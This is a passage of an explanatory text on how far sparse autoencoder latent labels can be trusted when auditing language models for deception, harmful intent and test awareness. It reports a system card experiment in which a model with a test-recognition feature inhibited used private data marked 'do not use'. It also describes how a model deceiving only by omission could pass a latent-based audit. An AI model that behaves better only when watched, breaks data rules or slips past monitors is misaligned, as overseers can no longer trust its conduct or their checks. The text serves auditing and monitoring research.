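Tests that check only whether a latent is active ignore how active it is. In Zhang and Wang's alternative, a scorer ranks three texts on which the latent has a low, a medium and a high value. They compared correct labels for 80 synthetic latents with wrong ones that swapped the high and medium texts. The correct label scored higher on the ranking test for all 80 latents, but for at most 22 on each test of whether the latent was active.

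### A latent labelled "deception"

A hypothetical example shows how a good score can hide a gap. Suppose an auditor has 10,000 responses from a language model, of which 950 are deceptive. Most of the deceptive responses contain false statements, but 190 mislead only by leaving out important facts. A latent labelled "deception" behaves as follows:

| Type of response | Number | Latent active | Latent inactive |
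|---|---|---|---|
| False statements | 760 | 665 | 95 |
| Misleading omissions | 190 | 0 | 190 |
| Honest | 9,050 | 35 | 9,015 |

When the latent is active, the response is deceptive in 665 of 700 cases (95%). The latent is active on 665 of the 950 deceptive responses (70%), but on none of the omissions. Feature absorption could explain this gap if a narrower latent is active on omissions instead.

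The label would be about 96% accurate in a detection test on equal numbers of active and inactive responses. If the latent activated on every deceptive response, with the same 35 false alarms, accuracy would rise only to 98%. Missed deceptive responses have little effect on the score because they make up only 2% of the inactive responses.

An inactive latent is some evidence against deception in general, since 3.1% of responses with an inactive latent are deceptive, compared with 9.5% of all responses. It is no evidence against omissions, which make up 2.0% of responses with an inactive latent and 1.9% of all responses. An auditor who knew only the label and the 70% figure would wrongly treat an inactive latent as evidence against both.

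The mistake becomes more serious when the auditor combines many responses. If the latent missed each deceptive response independently with a probability of 30%, it would miss ten in a row with a probability of 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. An auditor who saw the latent stay inactive might conclude that the model almost certainly hadn't produced ten deceptive responses. But the latent would miss all ten if they were omissions, so a model that deceived people only by omission could pass the whole audit.

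### How often labels fail

Kim and colleagues asked three interpretability researchers to assess 16,384 latents from one layer of Gemma-2-9B. By their estimates, labels adequately explained 45% to 51% of the latents. Another 43% to 46% were noisy, meaning the texts that activated them had no clear pattern in common. No label could describe these latents well, so improving them would require a better SAE.

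The percentages are rough. Each researcher assigned final categories to only 85 to 106 latents by hand, and a classifier extended those judgements to the rest. The researchers' judgements agreed fairly well with a reference set that one of the paper's authors had prepared with help from a language model, but the classifier's judgements agreed with it poorly.

Automatic scores were worse at finding the noisy latents. A rule based only on scores classed 58% of the noisy latents in the reference set as well explained. Its cut-off was an average score of 0.35, below the 0.5 that guessing would give, so a stricter rule would presumably have passed fewer.

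Some failures can't be seen from a single label. One latent was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own latent. Each label looked accurate until a researcher compared the two latents. An auditor who relied on the "sta" label would have missed "state", a very common word.

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, tested labels in the opposite direction by asking a language model to write texts that fit a label and measuring how often these texts activated the latent. They compared the default labels on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring latents, with labels written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by models they had trained for the task. The table gives the success rates for two layers of each model.

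| Model | Default labels | Claude labels | SAEExplainer labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 21%, 28% | 40%, 49% | 46%, 55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34%, 28% | 56%, 50% | 58%, 52% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 38%, 16% | 44%, 19% | 54%, 27% |

Stronger language models wrote better labels, so some failures come from the label writer rather than the latent. SAEExplainer had an advantage on this test because He and colleagues trained it to write labels whose texts activate the latent. Even so, in every case, more than 40% of the texts written from its labels failed to activate the latent.

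The default label for one latent described web development and programming instructions, but a text about HTML written from this label didn't activate the latent. SAEExplainer's label named the Dart language and some of its libraries, and a text written from it produced an activation of 135.5, above the maximum of 80.6 in Neuronpedia's records. GPT-5 had labelled another latent as responding to verbs ending in "-s", but it responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

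Testing a feature on texts written from its label can reveal that the label is too broad, but using only the highest activation can hide this. SAEExplainer's training rewards a label according to the highest activation among its texts. A "deception" label could therefore get a high reward from one text containing a false statement, even if every text about omission failed to activate the feature. An auditor would need to check the results for each kind of deception separately.

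A simple average of label scores can also slightly overstate the quality of the labels an auditor encounters most. Zhang and Wang sampled more than 28,000 latents from over 600 SAEs and grouped them by their average share of the total activity on an input. The scorer ranked all three texts correctly 61.8% of the time for the quarter of latents with the largest shares and 64.1% of the time for the rest, compared with 16.7% for guessing. The difference is small, and two of the seven types of SAE didn't show it.

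In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described an extreme case in which an SAE could have a huge number of latents for specific word pairs and a few uninterpretable ones that account for most of the reconstruction. Its average label score would be excellent, though almost every activation would depend on latents that nobody understood. The team recommends weighting each latent's score by how often the latent is active.

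Zhang and Wang also describe latents that add nearly the same direction to the reconstruction in different contexts, a pattern they call feature sharding. For example, one latent might represent colour in text about women and another in some other context. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, they found one latent that was active on "the" and another that was active on possessives such as "whose", and the two were rarely active together. Adding either latent's decoder direction where both were normally inactive usually raised the probability of the same word, "aim". Labels based on where latents are active would describe these two by their contexts and leave out their similar effect. If deception were divided in this way, an auditor watching one latent would miss deception in the other contexts.

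### Comparing latents with probes

An auditor who already knows what to look for can train a probe on labelled examples instead of relying on an SAE's labels. Smith and colleagues compared the two approaches for detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. They wanted classifiers that would work on unfamiliar prompts, so they trained them on some datasets and jailbreaks (wordings meant to get round a model's safeguards) and tested them on others.

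The data included harmless requests with alarming wording, such as an instruction to count the words in a harmful prompt. A good classifier therefore had to classify requests by the user's intent, regardless of topic, much as people in Garner's filtering task report one dimension while another varies. The researchers expected SAEs to help because a probe using a few well-chosen latents should pick up fewer accidental patterns in the training data than one using the whole activation.

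The ordinary probe instead generalized better than the SAE probes. Its AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one, was 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. No single latent could fit even the training data properly. Probes that used about 20 latents fitted it well but did clearly worse than the ordinary probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Further training the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

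Part of the problem was that the SAE's reconstruction left out information. A probe trained on the reconstruction scored 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activations, and training the SAE further reduced this drop only to 0.039. Smith and colleagues could not tell how much of the remaining gap came from badly learned latents. The model may also have no simple unit for harmful intent, in which case even a perfect SAE wouldn't have one.

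One task can't settle how useful SAEs are, but other comparisons gave similar results. Smith and colleagues cite a study by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which ordinary probes also beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on 113 classification tasks. SAE probes did worse on average, including when training examples were scarce, unbalanced or wrongly labelled.

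More recently, Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, built a monitor for AI agents based on GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. Before each step, it uses an SAE to read the model's activations and predicts whether the agent needs an outside tool and how risky the next action is. Probes on the original activations predicted better, but Tatsat and Shater kept the SAE version because a reviewer can see which latents caused a warning. That benefit depends on accurate labels, since a misleading one could lead the reviewer to misunderstand the warning.

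In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) address this by discarding latents with poor labels. Their classifier detects AI-written text using only latents whose labels predicted their activity with a rank correlation above 0.7. On one test of unfamiliar text, it had an AUROC of 95.3%, compared with 85.6% for a Gemma model trained specifically as a detector. On familiar text, the Gemma detector did better, with 99.8% compared with 96.9%.

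The advantage on unfamiliar text probably came only partly from the SAE. The successful classifier used activations from the original Gemma model. The same method applied to the specially trained detector reached an AUROC of only 82.4% on that test, so training the model as a detector seems to have made it generalise less well. The result still shows that a classifier can discard latents with poor labels and remain accurate.

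### Discovering unexpected concepts

A probe can't find a concept that nobody has thought to label. In their position paper, Peng and colleagues argue that this explains the mixed record of SAEs. The negative results come from tasks where researchers specify the concept beforehand, such as detecting harmful intent, while the positive results come from tasks where they are trying to discover it, such as finding which topics make people click on a headline or what a model represents when it does addition.

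While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues found that one of the SAE latents that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a classifier could have succeeded by detecting questions instead of harm. They corrected this and other formatting differences before training their probes, so some of the ordinary probe's success on unfamiliar prompts may have depended on what they learned from the SAE.

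Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods, such as looking at the texts that an ordinary probe scores highest, could also reveal these accidental patterns. SAEs may still save time, because their latents are available before anyone trains a probe, but researchers haven't shown that SAEs find problems that other methods can't.

A label used for discovery doesn't have to be very accurate. If the "question mark" latent had really responded to polite requests, the researchers would have noticed when they looked at the prompts. They would have lost a little time, but their conclusion about the dataset would still have rested on the prompts themselves.

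Audits of a model's behaviour can use latents in the same way. Smith and colleagues lowered the priority of basic SAE research after these results, but they still recommend SAEs for exploring mysterious failures in models. They cite auditing work by Marks and colleagues as a promising example.

### Latents in system cards

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025), which describes the model and its safety tests, reports an audit of whether the model behaved well in tests partly because it recognised them as tests. The audit began with labelled internal features and then tested those features.

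The auditors compared the model's features at different stages of training. On prompts designed to elicit misbehaviour, a feature labelled "fake or suspicious content" became more active as training progressed. This suggested that the model had become better at detecting artificial situations, but the label and the trend were not enough to show that the feature affected the model's behaviour.

The auditors therefore inhibited this feature and others related to recognising tests. Misconduct became more common across many simulated situations, though no more common than in the earlier models Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. In one situation, the model normally refused to train another model on private user data marked "do not use". With the "fake or suspicious content" feature inhibited, it used the data and acknowledged that it was breaking the rules.

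The experiment is better evidence that the feature influences behaviour than that its label is exact, because a feature for general caution might produce much the same result. According to the card, recognising a test could also improve behaviour by reminding the model of its ethical principles, without any strategy to deceive the testers.

The auditors also tested the features without intervening on the model. They collected ten responses from an earlier version of the model to each of 100 tempting prompts. Among responses that didn't mention being in a test, low feature values predicted misconduct better than chance, but only weakly. Anthropic concludes that the features explain a small part of the variation in behaviour. Their values would therefore be poor evidence of whether the model was about to misbehave.

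In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), Anthropic lists SAE features among the practical tools it tried when investigating the model's behaviour. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company used latents with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", and identified the important ones by estimating their effect on the output. These estimates usefully supplement the labels because a latent can be active without influencing what the model does.

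Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that turns an activation directly into text, without a fixed list of latents. One motivation is that the output of tools such as SAEs needs expert interpretation. An auditor still has to check whether the text is true of the model, since a fluent description can be wrong, just as a label can.

### What each use requires

The same label may be good enough for one use and dangerous for another:

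| Use | What has to be true | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Generating hypotheses | The label points to something worth examining | Test the idea on the original texts or the model's behaviour |
| Confirming presence | The concept is nearly always present when the latent is active | Measure false alarms on realistic inputs, including near misses |
| Certifying absence | The latent is active on every kind of case | Measure missed cases separately for each subtype |
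| Intervening | Changing the latent has the intended effect and few others | Test behaviour, with other directions as controls |

**Confirming presence** depends on how common the concept is. The hypothetical "deception" latent was right 95% of the time when 9.5% of responses were deceptive. Suppose only one response in a thousand is deceptive in ordinary use. If the latent still catches 70% of these and is active on 0.39% of honest responses, then in a million responses it would flag 700 deceptive ones and about 3,860 honest ones. Only 15% of the flagged responses would be deceptive. That may be acceptable if a person reviews each one, but not if the system automatically punishes a user or shuts down an agent.

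The test should also include near misses. For deception, these could be jokes, fiction and honest mistakes, which random samples may rarely contain. The auditor should also set a threshold for the latent's value, because a label that describes strong activity may not fit weak activity.

**Certifying absence** is much harder. An auditor needs examples of every relevant subtype, chosen without checking whether the latent is active on them. If the latent is active on all n independent examples of a subtype, the auditor can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 3/n of such cases. Showing a miss rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 examples with no misses, and each subtype, such as misleading omissions, needs its own 300. These figures hold only for cases like the examples, so they don't cover kinds of deception that nobody thought to include.

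The SAE may also have no latent for a rare concept. Korznikov and colleagues trained four types of SAE on synthetic data in which some factors were far more common than others. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the factors, and the best, TopK, recovered 43%. The recovered factors were almost all among the most common. Dangerous behaviour may be rare in the text used to train an SAE, so the lack of a "sabotage" latent would be weak evidence that the model doesn't represent sabotage.

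Auditors can reduce these risks by using an ordinary probe alongside the latents, since a probe can also detect information that the SAE's reconstruction loses. However, the probe can have gaps too if its training examples leave out a subtype. Auditors can also look for other latents with similar decoder directions, which may cover the missing contexts. None of the labelling scores described here is enough to certify that a concept is absent, because none measures how many cases of the concept a latent misses within each subtype.

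**Intervening** on a latent requires evidence of how it affects the model, because a label based on the texts that activate it may not describe its effects. Researchers should compare the intervention's effect with that of equally large changes along other directions, and check whether it also affects unrelated concepts. They also need to intervene on the system whose behavior they want to change. Tatsat and Shater set selected latents to zero and measured how their monitor's predictions changed. This shows which latents the monitor relies on but, as they acknowledge, not whether those latents cause the agent to use a tool.

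Some interventions don't need labels. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) selected the latents whose activity differed most between safe and unsafe responses, then used their decoder directions as a starting point for training models to refuse harmful requests. Updating only 0.19% of Gemma-2-9B's parameters this way produced a safety rate of up to 99.6%, 7.4 percentage points higher than retraining all of them. The researchers chose the latents by measuring their activity and judged the result by the model's responses, so a wrong label would not have changed the outcome, though it could have misled anyone who used the labels to explain why the training worked.
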